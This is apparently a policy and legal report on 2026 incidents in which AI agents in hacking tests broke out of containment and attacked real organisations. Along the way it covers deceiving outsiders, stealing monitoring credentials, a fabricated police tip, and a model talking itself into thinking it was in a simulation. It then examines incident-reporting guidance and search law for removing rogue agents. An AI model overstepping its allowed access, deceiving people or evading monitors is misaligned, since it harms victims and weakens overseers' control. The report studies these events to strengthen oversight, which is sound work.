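AISI accepts part of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, though other agents misbehaved even when they had a permitted solution. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had not thought that models trained to behave well needed this instruction. In August, AISI could not say how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. When AISI later replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target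 was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, which makes an innocent misunderstanding less likely.

The unauthorised activity began on 25 July. Three days later, general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving one of AISI's systems, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise live. It published its account on 4 August and paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had restricted internet access, added live monitoring and resumed most of its testing.

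### More cases, and long delays

After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own hacking tests and found three in which Claude had got into a real organisation's systems. A contractor's testing environment was supposed to be sealed but was connected to the internet, and Claude's instructions wrongly described it as offline.

Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that the oldest of the three models, Opus 4.7, recognised that the target was real and kept attacking. Mythos 5 also recognised this, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model concluded that the target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. This is weak evidence that developers can reduce the problem.

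OpenAI then disclosed a similar accident with the same contractor, and Meta reported that one of its models had exploited a weakness at another company. Some commentators suspected a publicity stunt, according to Pinsent Masons, but this is a poor explanation for the two best-documented cases. Hugging Face raised the alarm before OpenAI came forward, and AISI is a government body with no model to sell.

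By October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions in training or testing. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, gives this figure and puts the likely total above 80, based on the author's own count. Mitiga may benefit from concern about agents. About half the incidents reached an outside party. Some involved government services, including the Australian Medicare portal and US visa forms.

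Some incidents took months to be detected, reported or confirmed. One of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip on 18 July that went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. Independent researchers found some incidents before the companies disclosed them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

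### The American guidance of October

On 16 October the NSA, CISA and the civilian National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents. They define a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that breach their operator's limits on the task or weaken human oversight. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that those limits can be explicit or implicit. The British case therefore counts, even though no written rule barred the agents from deceiving strangers.

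An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If an agent obeys commands that a criminal hid in a web page, the agencies regard the agent as instructed and the event as an ordinary cyberattack. The document's examples of control incidents include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and the movement of physical machinery, so an incident need not involve hacking. A "near-miss" is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but did not.

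The practices follow five stages:

1. Prepare: operators give agents only the access they need, and assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. Senior leaders must be satisfied with the risk before a run starts.
2. Detect: operators watch the model, the software around it, the computer it runs on and the network. They keep agents away from the monitors and plant decoys that raise an alarm if an agent strays.
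3. Respond: they shut down the agents involved, pause similar ones and cancel any credentials the agents obtained.
4. Recover: they rebuild from clean copies and replay the incident to check that the new controls would catch it.
5. Report: they tell everyone affected, meet any legal duties, and share what they learned with the government and, where appropriate, the public.

Operators should keep time-stamped logs that nobody can secretly alter, detailed enough to reconstruct each agent's actions, tool use and recorded reasoning. They should also preserve the model's weights, the test environment and records of any actions that the controls blocked. Lawyers writing in National Law Review warn companies to make sure this record-keeping meets their privacy obligations before an incident occurs. An agent's log can contain whatever the agent read, including other people's messages.

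NIST, the NSA and CISA ask companies to voluntarily report incidents and near-misses, in addition to any reports the law requires. These voluntary reports go to NIST's testing centre and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The NSA also decides which new models need special handling before release. The reports would help it make those decisions, but a company might be less frank with an agency that will judge its next model.

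The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It says the practices "may also apply" to businesses that use agents, but it offers little to the victims, most of whom were not running the agents that harmed them. The TechRadar article also criticises the guidance for leaving accounts and access tokens, which agents use to act on other systems, out of its layers of monitoring. NIST has said later work may cover agents more fully, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

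### Who can see what an agent did

Several organisations may each hold part of the record of an incident. Unless a government ran the test or was the victim, it usually sees these records only if their owners hand them over.

| Record | What it can show | How a government sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's logs | The agent's reasoning, messages and use of tools | Through the company's report, or directly if a public body runs the test |
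| Cloud provider's records | New machines, accounts and administrator credentials | Through a report by the provider or its customer |
| Agent identities | Which agent made a request and what it had permission to do | Through a company's report, or directly on government systems |
| Network traffic | Where data went and how much | Directly on government networks, otherwise through the network's operator |
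| Victim's records | What the agent did to its target | Through the victim's report, or directly if the victim is a public body |

Search and interception powers can give a state more direct access, within legal limits.

The developer's logs are the most informative because they can show why an agent did something. OpenAI later estimated that the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, according to The Western Journal's *OpenAI Program Escaped, Went on Hacking Spree, Exposed Other Company’s Confidential Info*. The agents had obtained credentials for one of OpenAI's monitoring tools, so logs kept on the same network may not be safe.

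A cloud provider can keep separate records. Its logs could show that a new administrator credential was created, but might not show whether an agent or an engineer created it. On 19 July, a model in another of OpenAI's tests created such a credential from material that earlier agents had left behind. At a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May, before most of the cases became public, participants wanted contracts to specify which supplier must warn the others, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

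Identity schemes are meant to make agents recognisable. In May, CISA (2026), the NSA and partner agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published guidance on adopting agents. According to TechInformed, the agencies advise organisations to keep a registry of trusted agents, tie each agent's identity to a role, and refuse any agent or key not on the list. Agents and services should also prove their identities to each other when they connect.

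Such a scheme helps investigators find the agent responsible, but it has two gaps. OpenAI's agents used real Hugging Face credentials, which can make an intruder look like a legitimate user. An agent could also use its own permissions for something its task does not allow. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* gives the example of an agent that is allowed to inspect a project's code but has no authority to contact its maintainer.

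Network monitoring caught the British agents because one of them used Tor, a service that hides where internet traffic comes from. Monitoring is less useful when agents behave like ordinary users. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department between May and August, and an incomplete application from an agent looks much like one from a person.

Victims' own records of an intrusion don't depend on the developer's honesty. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that Hugging Face published a reconstruction of roughly 17,600 actions by the intruding agents. But many organisations delete their logs after about 90 days. Australia heard from OpenAI six days before logs on that schedule would have been deleted. The logs of the three companies that Gemini broke into might already have been gone by the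 time Google confirmed the breach.

### Plans to make reporting compulsory

Alejandro Ortega proposed a fuller system in March 2025, more than a year before these incidents. It borrows from the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, and has three phases. First, the law would define an AI incident and require a developer to prepare a "national security case" before deploying a frontier model. Second, the developer would have to notify a government agency of any incident. Third, the agency would help change the developer's safety and security procedures to prevent a recurrence.

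The third phase is the most useful addition to the October guidance, which leaves each company to decide whether its own repairs are good enough. However, Ortega designed the system for models already in use. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test, so the system might not have covered it. A law written today would need to cover testing too.

A Senate bill would impose a narrower duty, requiring the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours. The Super Intelligence Force, the president's AI task force, is also considering compulsory reporting, and its chair, Jay Clayton, cited the visa applications as a reason for it. He said developers were responsible for what their agents did, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

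The task force met on 12 November to discuss how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI. One option was to let them disclose attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. The Pentagon's Emil Michael described progress towards national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. The government's statement did not say whether reporting would be compulsory or which sectors it would cover. Reuters reported no decisions or timetable, according to Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump busca que bancos* (2026).

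According to Ekonomist, Michael is in charge of the reporting rules for AI laboratories. He also wrote the Pentagon's risk assessment of Anthropic, in which he counted the company's press statements against it. A company in a dispute with the Pentagon could reasonably worry about how officials would use its reports. Sending the reports to a civilian recipient, or barring their use in procurement disputes, would reduce that worry.

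The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already gives some legal protection to businesses that share information about digital threats. It also covers defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules. The Act was due to expire in December 2026, and the administration has not said whether the protection it discussed would replace or extend it.

Reports would also need a common form, because records are hard to compare when one company calls an event a safety anomaly and another calls it a cyber incident. The Eurasia Review article proposes a short standard record of the agent's task, the limit it crossed, the evidence, how the operator stopped it, who was affected and the conditions for restarting. Victims and regulators could receive technical details that the public version left out. NIST plans to study what AI incident reports should contain and to update its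 general advice on handling incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### Do the incidents justify state monitoring?

Officials have drawn different lessons from the same events. Edacheril Mathew, chief information officer of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, said the events reinforced his view that agents may carry out large cyberattacks in the future. In his account, reported by ExecutiveGov, AI systems at three companies broke out of containment and exchanged information with each other. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told The Indian Express that the AISI incident showed why Britain needed an organisation to test AI.

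Mathew's description fits OpenAI's case but not the others. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says that OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic's and Meta's were connected to the internet by accident, and AISI's had internet access by design. He says nobody was monitoring the agents properly in any of these cases. Mathew proposes a modest remedy, which is to set clear limits on what agents may do on classified networks.

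Researchers disagree about how to interpret the failures. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thinks "going rogue" is a misleading way to describe systems that people built to hack and then placed in permissive conditions. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, finds it worrying that models from several developers keep choosing unauthorised routes, even though their makers stand to gain billions by preventing it. Mitchell's point is a good reason not to treat 10 in 122 as a failure rate for public products, which have filters and closer monitoring. It is less reassuring about copies without those protections, and OpenAI expects that open models, which users can modify, will soon have comparable abilities.

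A duty to report near-misses might have helped Hugging Face. Metz and Stone write in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI's staff knew by late May that models were reaching the internet, more than six weeks before the break-in. Around that time, the models also began finding Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI thinks this was unrelated to the later attack, but a warning would still have given Hugging Face a reason to check its security.

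Reporting works only if someone recognises that an incident has happened. OpenAI's staff saw the June alarm and let the test continue. Anthropic learned of its three cases only by searching old records, so a law that required companies to report known incidents would not have revealed them any sooner. A useful law would also require companies to look for incidents, for example through live monitoring and regular searches of past tests.

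The companies' record on honesty is mixed. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the intrusion within a day of detecting it, brought in outside reviewers and published the warnings it had missed. Anthropic searched for incidents that nobody had accused it of. But some cases became public only because independent researchers found them, and Infobae cites The Next Web's view that the industry is unlikely to volunteer bad news. A government monitor would not necessarily do better, since AISI, a state body with many experts, failed to watch its own test in real time.

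These incidents support a legal duty to report such incidents, with independent inspectors who can examine a developer's logs and check that the reports are complete. They give much less support to monitoring the people who use AI, because the agents in the main cases were running in tests by developers or AISI, and a government reading every customer's conversations would have missed them.

Monitoring an AI provider's customers might catch criminal misuse, such as an extortion campaign that the security company Sysdig documented, in which an AI agent carried out nearly every step without human direction. But if a criminal gave the agent its goal, the campaign was not a control incident under the October definition. A government that wants to monitor customers should therefore justify this with evidence of crime, not with the failures at OpenAI and AISI.

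## What the law allows when a government searches for an AI agent

Most search law is older than AI agents, so it is easiest to see how it applies through an invented case. Suppose the FBI and the NSA suspect that an AI agent is running on three computers. The first is a server in Virginia that a small design firm rents from an American cloud company. The second is a nurse's home computer in Ohio, which also holds her family photographs and tax returns. The third is a server in Frankfurt that a charity rents from a German hosting company. The agent used stolen passwords to get into all three. Officials don't know who launched it or whether anyone is still giving it orders.

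No American or European court has recognised a right to privacy for an AI agent. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects "the people" against unreasonable searches of their "persons, houses, papers, and effects", and "the people" does not include software. But the design firm, the nurse and the charity have rights in their accounts and machines, and so do strangers whose messages the agent has read or answered. The owner of a machine could therefore object to a police search of it for an agent, unless there was an emergency.

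### Asking first

The simplest way for the FBI to search the Ohio computer is to ask the nurse for permission. If she freely agrees, the FBI needs no warrant, and she can limit the search to programs that are running and exclude her photographs. Officers should probably ask her in person, because the AI agent might read an email before she does.

The cloud company can inspect its own machines and suspend the design firm's server if their contract allows it. It has less freedom to give the government what it finds, because the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that serve the public from voluntarily disclosing the contents of customers' communications, or from voluntarily giving customer records to the government.

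The Act has exceptions. The company can disclose the design firm's stored files if the firm consents. It can disclose what it must to protect its own rights or property, which might cover the agent's program but hardly the firm's whole mailbox. It can also disclose messages if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay.

An agent interfering with hospital equipment would easily meet the emergency test, but one that was only stealing data or money might not, however large the sums. The exception also leaves the decision to the company, which can refuse if it doubts there is an emergency. While officials go to court, they can still require the company to preserve existing records for 90 days, and for another 90 if they ask again. The real incidents of 2026 showed that organisations often delete their logs after about 90 days,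 so this power could determine whether anyone finds out what the agent did.

Federal wiretap law also lets the owner of a computer invite the government to intercept a trespasser's traffic on it without a court order. This exception may not cover the AI agent in the invented case, because the law defines a trespasser as a "person" who gets in without authorisation, and its definition of a person covers individuals and organisations. A court might read "person" broadly enough to include the agent, since Congress wanted victims of break-ins to be able to get help. A careful government lawyer would still ask for a court order before watching the agent's traffic live.

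### A warrant without a criminal

If the owners refuse, or officials think it too risky to ask, the government normally needs a warrant. To get one, officers must show a judge probable cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) describes this as more than reasonable suspicion but less than proof that something is more likely true than false. Officers must link the material they want both to criminal activity and to the place they want to search. The warrant must also describe the place and the items specifically, which is fairly easy when the search covers one rented server and one home computer.

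In the 1970s the Supreme Court decided that people lose their expectation of privacy in bank records and dialled phone numbers because they share them with a business. That rule gave the government a good argument that it needed no warrant for many records held by companies. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the rule by holding that police conducted a search when they obtained seven days of a robbery suspect's phone-location records from a wireless carrier. Police generally need a warrant for such a search.

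The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union, police used a warrant to make Google identify phones that had been within 150 metres of it. Google supplied anonymous data on 19 users, then more about nine of them, and finally the names of three. Six justices agreed that obtaining two hours of a man's location data was a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, compared the data to emails, documents and photographs, which people reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them.

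By that comparison, the design firm's files deserve the same protection on a rented server. The federal appeals court that covers Ohio had already reached a similar result for stored emails in 2010. Justice Samuel Alito argued in the main dissent in *Chatrie* that the robber had chosen to turn on Google's location service. The government could make the same argument about a customer who chooses to rent a server. But the majority did not accept that argument, and it is weaker for private files than for a record of someone's visit to a public place.

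*Chatrie* matters even more if officials don't yet know where the agent is. They might know only some of its behavior, such as an unusual pattern of connections, and ask the cloud company to name every customer whose server shows that pattern. Like the Google search, this would examine many innocent people's records to find one suspect. The justices left open whether such a warrant can be valid. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) describes the same uncertainty about warrants that ask Google who typed particular search terms. Officials may also want chatbot conversations in which someone first instructed the agent. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* discussed that issue shortly before *Chatrie*.

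The requirement to link the search to a crime may be hard to meet when an AI agent acts on its own. A person who knowingly exploited a previously unknown software flaw to enter someone else's system would break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) considers the question more complex when an AI agent does this, since the agent may be pursuing its assigned goal by methods that nobody authorised. Most crimes require a guilty state of mind. According to Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, prosecutors may struggle to hold any individual or company criminally responsible for an agent's misconduct and may turn to civil law instead.

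This probably wouldn't stop the first warrant in the invented case. Stolen passwords are good evidence of a crime, and officers don't have to know who committed it. But if they learn that no person told the agent to break in, they have weaker grounds for a second or third warrant. That is a problem for safety, because an agent that nobody directs may be harder to stop than one whose owner the police can arrest.

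Officers can learn a good deal without reading any messages. A court can let them record which addresses a computer exchanges traffic with. Investigators often use these records to find the victims of a botnet, a network of computers that a hacker has secretly taken over. Such an order for the Virginia server might have led officers to Ohio and Frankfurt.

### Deleting the agent by remote control

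Until 2016, federal judges could usually issue warrants only for computers in their own districts. The Justice Department complained that a large botnet might require action in all 94 federal districts at once. It also explained in *Ensuring Botnets Are Not Too Big to Investigate* that before officers can free an infected computer, they may have to get information from it, such as which version of the malicious program it is running.

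An amendment to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure lets a single judge authorise remote searches in other districts if someone has used technical means to hide the computer's location, or if officers are investigating a crime of computer damage and the damaged computers are in at least five districts.

The invented case involves only two American computers, so it does not meet the five-district condition. Officers know where both are and can get ordinary warrants. They could use the amended rule if the agent hid a third machine behind Tor, as one of the agents in the British tests did, or if it copied itself to hundreds of home computers. The FBI has already removed malicious code on that scale.

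*Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices* (Edgar, 2024) describes the main precedents. In 2021 a Chinese group used flaws in Microsoft's email software to plant programs that gave it continuing access to other people's servers. Many owners failed to install Microsoft's repair, so the FBI obtained a warrant and sent the programs a command to delete themselves. In January 2024 the Justice Department announced a similar operation against Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that had hijacked hundreds of old home and office routers to form a botnet. Officers obtained four nearly identical warrants from judges in Houston and used the malware's own communication system to send it a command to delete itself. A court let them wait up to 60 days before notifying the routers' owners. In February the department announced the removal of another botnet, run by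 Russian military intelligence.

These operations are strong legal precedents for deleting an AI agent from the computers of people who have done nothing wrong, but they are weaker practical precedents. The FBI knew exactly how the router malware worked, and the malware accepted a command to delete itself. An AI agent may not accept such a command, and it may notice the attempt to delete it and copy itself elsewhere. If the nurse had legally downloaded an open AI model for her own use, officers might also mistake it for the agent.

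To avoid that mistake, they would have to search the nurse's computer. When members of Congress asked about the new rule in 2016, the Justice Department replied that making infected computers send back a signal might be legal, but searching "related private files" would not, according to The Washington Times (2019). That limit would be hard to respect if the agent kept its notes in the same folder as the nurse's tax returns.

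Edgar, a former intelligence privacy official, praises the results of the takedowns but objects to the legal method. A judge who reviews a warrant application hears only from the government and decides only whether there is probable cause, not whether the operation will work or what it might break. Edgar quotes another legal scholar, James Dempsey, who said in 2021 that the government had "crossed a Rubicon" by entering computers whose owners were not suspected of anything. Mayer's *Government Hacking* adds that, in unsealed court files, the government followed the rules inconsistently on matters such as how long a search could last and whether the owner was notified.

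Edgar would replace these warrants with a special law, for use where voluntary methods have failed. The government could remove malicious code only from innocent owners' hijacked devices, without disrupting the devices' normal work or copying anything else. Judges could get independent technical advice, and officials would have to report afterwards whether the operation worked.

Edgar wrote the proposal for botnets, but it suits AI agents even better. Independent advice is more useful when nobody can predict how the program will react. Since the power would depend on a device being hijacked, not on a person being guilty, officials could use it even if they were sure that nobody had told the agent to break in.

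### Can an AI agent be a foreign spy?

The NSA would probably rely on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which lets a special court approve surveillance for intelligence purposes without evidence of an ordinary crime. For a target inside the United States, the government must usually show probable cause that the target is a "foreign power", such as a foreign government or terrorist group, or an "agent of a foreign power".

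An AI agent can be an "agent of a foreign power" under FISA only if it is a "person", which the Act defines as any individual or any "group, entity, association, corporation, or foreign power". The government's best argument is that "entity" is broad enough to include software. But every other item in the list is a human being, a group of human beings or a legal organisation, and courts normally interpret a general word in light of the words around it. No court is known to have decided the question, but a judge would probably find that a program is not a person.

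Even if the judge disagreed, an agent that nobody controls isn't working for a foreign power. If Chinese intelligence had launched the agent and was directing it, the government could name the Chinese service as its target and treat the agent as the service's equipment, like a hidden microphone, without having to call the software a spy. But evidence of who was behind the agent would be hard to find, and the officials in the invented case lack it.

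If the agent isn't a person, the NSA may be free to listen to traffic between two copies of it when no human is involved, since FISA's main definitions of surveillance depend on a person's communications or a person's reasonable expectation of privacy. But nobody can know in advance that every message will be of that kind, because the agent might also be writing to the nurse's colleagues in her name.

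### Section 702 after its expiry

Section 702 of FISA is a broader power. It lets intelligence agencies make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners believed to be abroad, without a court order for each target. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

Congress let section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but surveillance under it continues. Each year the FISA court approves certifications that set the scope of collection, and the law allows collection to run until they expire. The court last approved one in March, so by the Brennan Center's calculation the NSA can continue collecting until 17 March 2027. Companies still have to comply and risk fines of $250,000 a day if they refuse, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026).

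The lapse also ended the part of FISA used to target Americans overseas. It did not affect individual court orders or FISA's emergency powers, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026).

Before Section 702 lapsed, Senator Chuck Grassley warned that lawsuits might interrupt collection, while Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union expected no immediate consequences (both quoted in Shutt, *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*). Hamadanchy has been right so far. In November, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified that the number of communications collected had not fallen substantially (Banner and Backbone, *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*). Clayton still wanted a quick renewal in case companies began refusing to cooperate.

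Section 702 would be of little use against the three computers in the hypothetical case. The target must be a person outside the United States, a test that makes no sense for software running in two countries at once. The NSA could instead target a foreigner overseas who appeared to be sending the agent instructions. That search would have to fit the March 2026 certification, which the government has not published, so outsiders cannot tell whether it covers AI agents.

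If the foreigner had exchanged messages with the nurse's account, the NSA would collect her side of the conversation too. The FBI could later search the database for her name without a warrant. It made 7,413 such searches for Americans' information in 2025, up from 5,518 in 2024 but down from 119,383 in 2022. These warrantless searches are the main obstacle to renewing the law. The House voted 235 to 191 in April to extend it to 2029 with tighter internal checks, but the Senate refused in June to take up the bill. Two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, want to renew the law before the new Congress meets in January, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Civil-liberties groups object to putting the renewal into the annual defence bill, because members would then get no separate vote on requiring warrants.

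### The server in Frankfurt

A warrant would not usually let American officers search a server in Germany. The hosting company in this case is German. If it were American, a 2018 law called the CLOUD Act would require it to produce data under its control, wherever it stored them.

The government's remaining options are to spy or to ask. Executive Order 12333, signed by President Reagan in 1981, governs most American intelligence collection abroad that FISA doesn't cover. No court approves this collection, but agencies follow procedures approved by the attorney general, which mainly protect Americans' information. The NSA could therefore break into the Frankfurt server without an American judge's approval, and the charity would have no say.

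Deleting the agent in Germany would go beyond gathering intelligence. It might count as a covert action, which requires a written finding by the US president and notice to the intelligence committees in Congress. It would also be a secret operation on an ally's territory. Germany and the United States both belong to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which provides 24-hour contact points and a procedure for quickly preserving data in another country. Unless the German authorities refused or could not act in time, breaking in would be hard to defend.

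### What companies may share with the government

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects businesses that share information about digital threats. It also lets a company monitor its own systems for security purposes, or someone else's with written consent, despite other privacy laws. The company may take defensive measures on those systems too. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025) notes that the Act protects companies from lawsuits over monitoring but not over defensive measures, so a company that damaged a customer's files while trying to stop the agent could still be sued.

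In the invented case, the cloud company could tell the FBI and the Frankfurt hosting company which addresses the agent used and how it got in. The cloud company would have to remove personal information it knew was unrelated to the threat. The Act defines a threat by what might happen to a computer system, so the company wouldn't have to show that any person intended the break-in. The Act therefore suits uncontrolled agents better than criminal law does. But sharing is voluntary, and the Act does not let the government enter the nurse's computer or the cloud company attack the Frankfurt server.

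On 5 December 2026 the Act is still in force, but its latest extension runs out on 11 December. It lapsed briefly during the government shutdown of autumn 2025 and again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act to 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act, has held up a long renewal because he wants it to deal with free-speech concerns.

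A lapse in the Act would matter more now. Business groups say the Treasury's new clearinghouse for AI-related software flaws, Gold Eagle, depends on the Act's protections. Companies could still report an uncontrolled agent without the Act, but their lawyers would have more reason to advise them to wait.

### Trump's memorandum on AI and national security

In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on how American military and intelligence agencies should use AI. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* (Council on Foreign Relations) dates the signing to 5 June, but *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) gives 6 June.

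Under section 2(d) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), agencies may not develop or use American AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". They must also respect the Constitution and the laws that protect "the privacy of American citizens", and agency heads are responsible for compliance. The rule covers surveillance carried out with AI, so if the FBI used an AI model to read through the cloud company's logs, the rule would apply to its use of that model, whatever the FBI was looking for.

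The ban adds little because it covers only surveillance that was already unlawful. It makes agency heads answerable for preventing such surveillance, but the memorandum creates no right that the nurse could enforce in court. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, which may contain more detailed rules that the public cannot see. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, criticizes the memorandum for replacing a Biden-era policy whose accompanying framework banned some uses of AI and required extra checks on others. EPIC also objects to the word "citizens" because constitutional protections extend to many non-citizens. For example, the Fourth Amendment would also protect the nurse if she were a Canadian with a green card.

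Section 4(e) of the memorandum points towards more surveillance. It requires the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information about foreign AI technologies that threaten America's security, economy or competitive position. That could include a foreign laboratory that had lost control of an agent, but also one that was simply competing well with American companies.

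### European limits

German police would also need legal grounds to break into the Frankfurt server. In 2008 Germany's Constitutional Court recognised a right to the confidentiality and integrity of one's own computer systems. The state may secretly enter a computer only if the facts point to a concrete danger to something of overriding importance, such as human life or the existence of the state, and it generally needs a judge's order. Because the German test is based on danger, the lack of a human criminal would matter less than under an American warrant. The charity could also consent to the search, which would be quicker.

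The European Court of Human Rights has set limits on searching whole communications networks. *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021) concerned a British programme, revealed by Edward Snowden, in which an intelligence agency intercepted internet traffic in bulk and picked out messages with search terms called selectors. The court's Grand Chamber accepted that a state may intercept in bulk to protect national security, but it required "end-to-end safeguards". The state must assess at each stage whether its measures are necessary and proportionate, an independent body must authorise the operation at the start, and independent supervisors must be able to review it during and after.

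The court found three faults in Britain's old law. A government minister, rather than an independent body, approved the warrants. Warrant applications did not describe the categories of selectors, and officials needed no prior internal approval to use selectors tied to identifiable people. The court also found that the law gave too little protection to journalists' confidential material.

The ruling would allow a German or British agency to scan internet cables for the agent's distinctive traffic if it had independent approval that specified the kinds of search term. The agency would need stronger reasons to use the nurse's email address as a search term. No judge approves the NSA's searches under Executive Order 12333, and the European Convention on Human Rights does not bind the United States. The charity would therefore have more protection against surveillance by its own government than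 by the United States.

Europe's newer AI laws add little here. The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private company uses them. If German police also used the same tool against ordinary fraud, the Act would apply to that use. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which countries began signing in 2024, lets governments leave out activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities still comply with human rights law. Both exclusions remove AI-specific duties such as documentation and risk assessment, but the ruling in *Big Brother Watch* still applies because it is based on a separate human rights treaty.

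### How far the search should go

European courts ask whether a measure is necessary and proportionate, and the same test is useful for the American part of the invented case. The test favours contacting the computers' owners first. In 2011 the FBI gave internet companies the addresses of computers infected by a botnet called Coreflood, and the companies warned their customers. The number of infected American computers fell from almost 800,000 to under 100,000. That is a good result for a voluntary method, but one surviving copy of an AI agent could matter more than thousands of computers still infected by a botnet.

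With only three known locations, the FBI could ask the nurse and the design firm for help, get warrants if they refused, and call the German police. Demanding data on all the cloud company's customers would be disproportionate at this stage. It might become reasonable if there were proof that the agent had spread to other servers, and if the company could check for it automatically and report only the matches to officials.

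Secrecy is easier to justify here than in most investigations, because the agent may read any notice that officials send to an infected machine. That reason no longer applies once they have removed the agent. Officials can generally delay notice of a criminal search for up to 30 days, although courts have allowed longer. Under FISA, by contrast, the design firm might never learn that the government had read its files, unless prosecutors wanted to use them as evidence. For that reason alone, officials should prefer a criminal warrant when they can get one.

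Even a lawful search can hurt innocent people. If the cloud company suspends the Virginia server, the design firm may be unable to work. A search by traffic pattern could also pick out security researchers, who run hacking agents in closed environments and keep copies of captured ones to study. If officers deleted those copies, they would destroy the material defenders need most. Some researchers might give up the work to avoid attention. A sensible warrant would require officers to make a sealed copy before deleting anything and to contact the account holder first when a research institution owns the machine.

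The strongest argument against all these steps is that they take time. An agent could spread while a judge was reading the application, and if it was helping someone attack a power grid, an hour might cost lives. American law already has several ways to act first:

- A provider may disclose messages at once if it believes that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.
- Officials may start recording the addresses a computer contacts during an ongoing attack or an immediate threat to national security, but must get a court order within 48 hours.
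- The attorney general may approve emergency surveillance under FISA and apply to the court within seven days. The target must still be a foreign power or its agent.
- Officers may search without a warrant if waiting would put lives at risk or let someone destroy evidence. A court can examine the decision afterwards if someone challenges it.

If the agent was spreading quickly but had only stolen money, and no foreign state was behind it, no emergency power would clearly let the FBI delete it from the nurse's computer while she was away. Congress could fill this gap by adding a short emergency power to a law like the one Edgar proposes. Officials would remove the agent first, then explain the removal to a judge within 48 hours and tell the nurse what they had done.

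The need for speed is a weaker argument for abandoning review altogether. In the OpenAI and British cases, the serious delays came before anyone understood what the agents were doing, and no judge had held up a search. Once someone has noticed a reason to search, a judge can approve a warrant by telephone, even at night.

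## Tracking AI chips and the customers who use them

Governments track AI chips to learn in advance who could build a powerful AI model, whereas police can apply for a warrant only once they suspect something. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and only a few companies design and make them. In *Global Compute and National Security*, Egan (2025) argues that this narrow supply chain makes compute much easier to control than know-how. Many people believe, for example, that the Chinese company DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's methods, and Egan mentions informal talk at Silicon Valley parties as one possible route.

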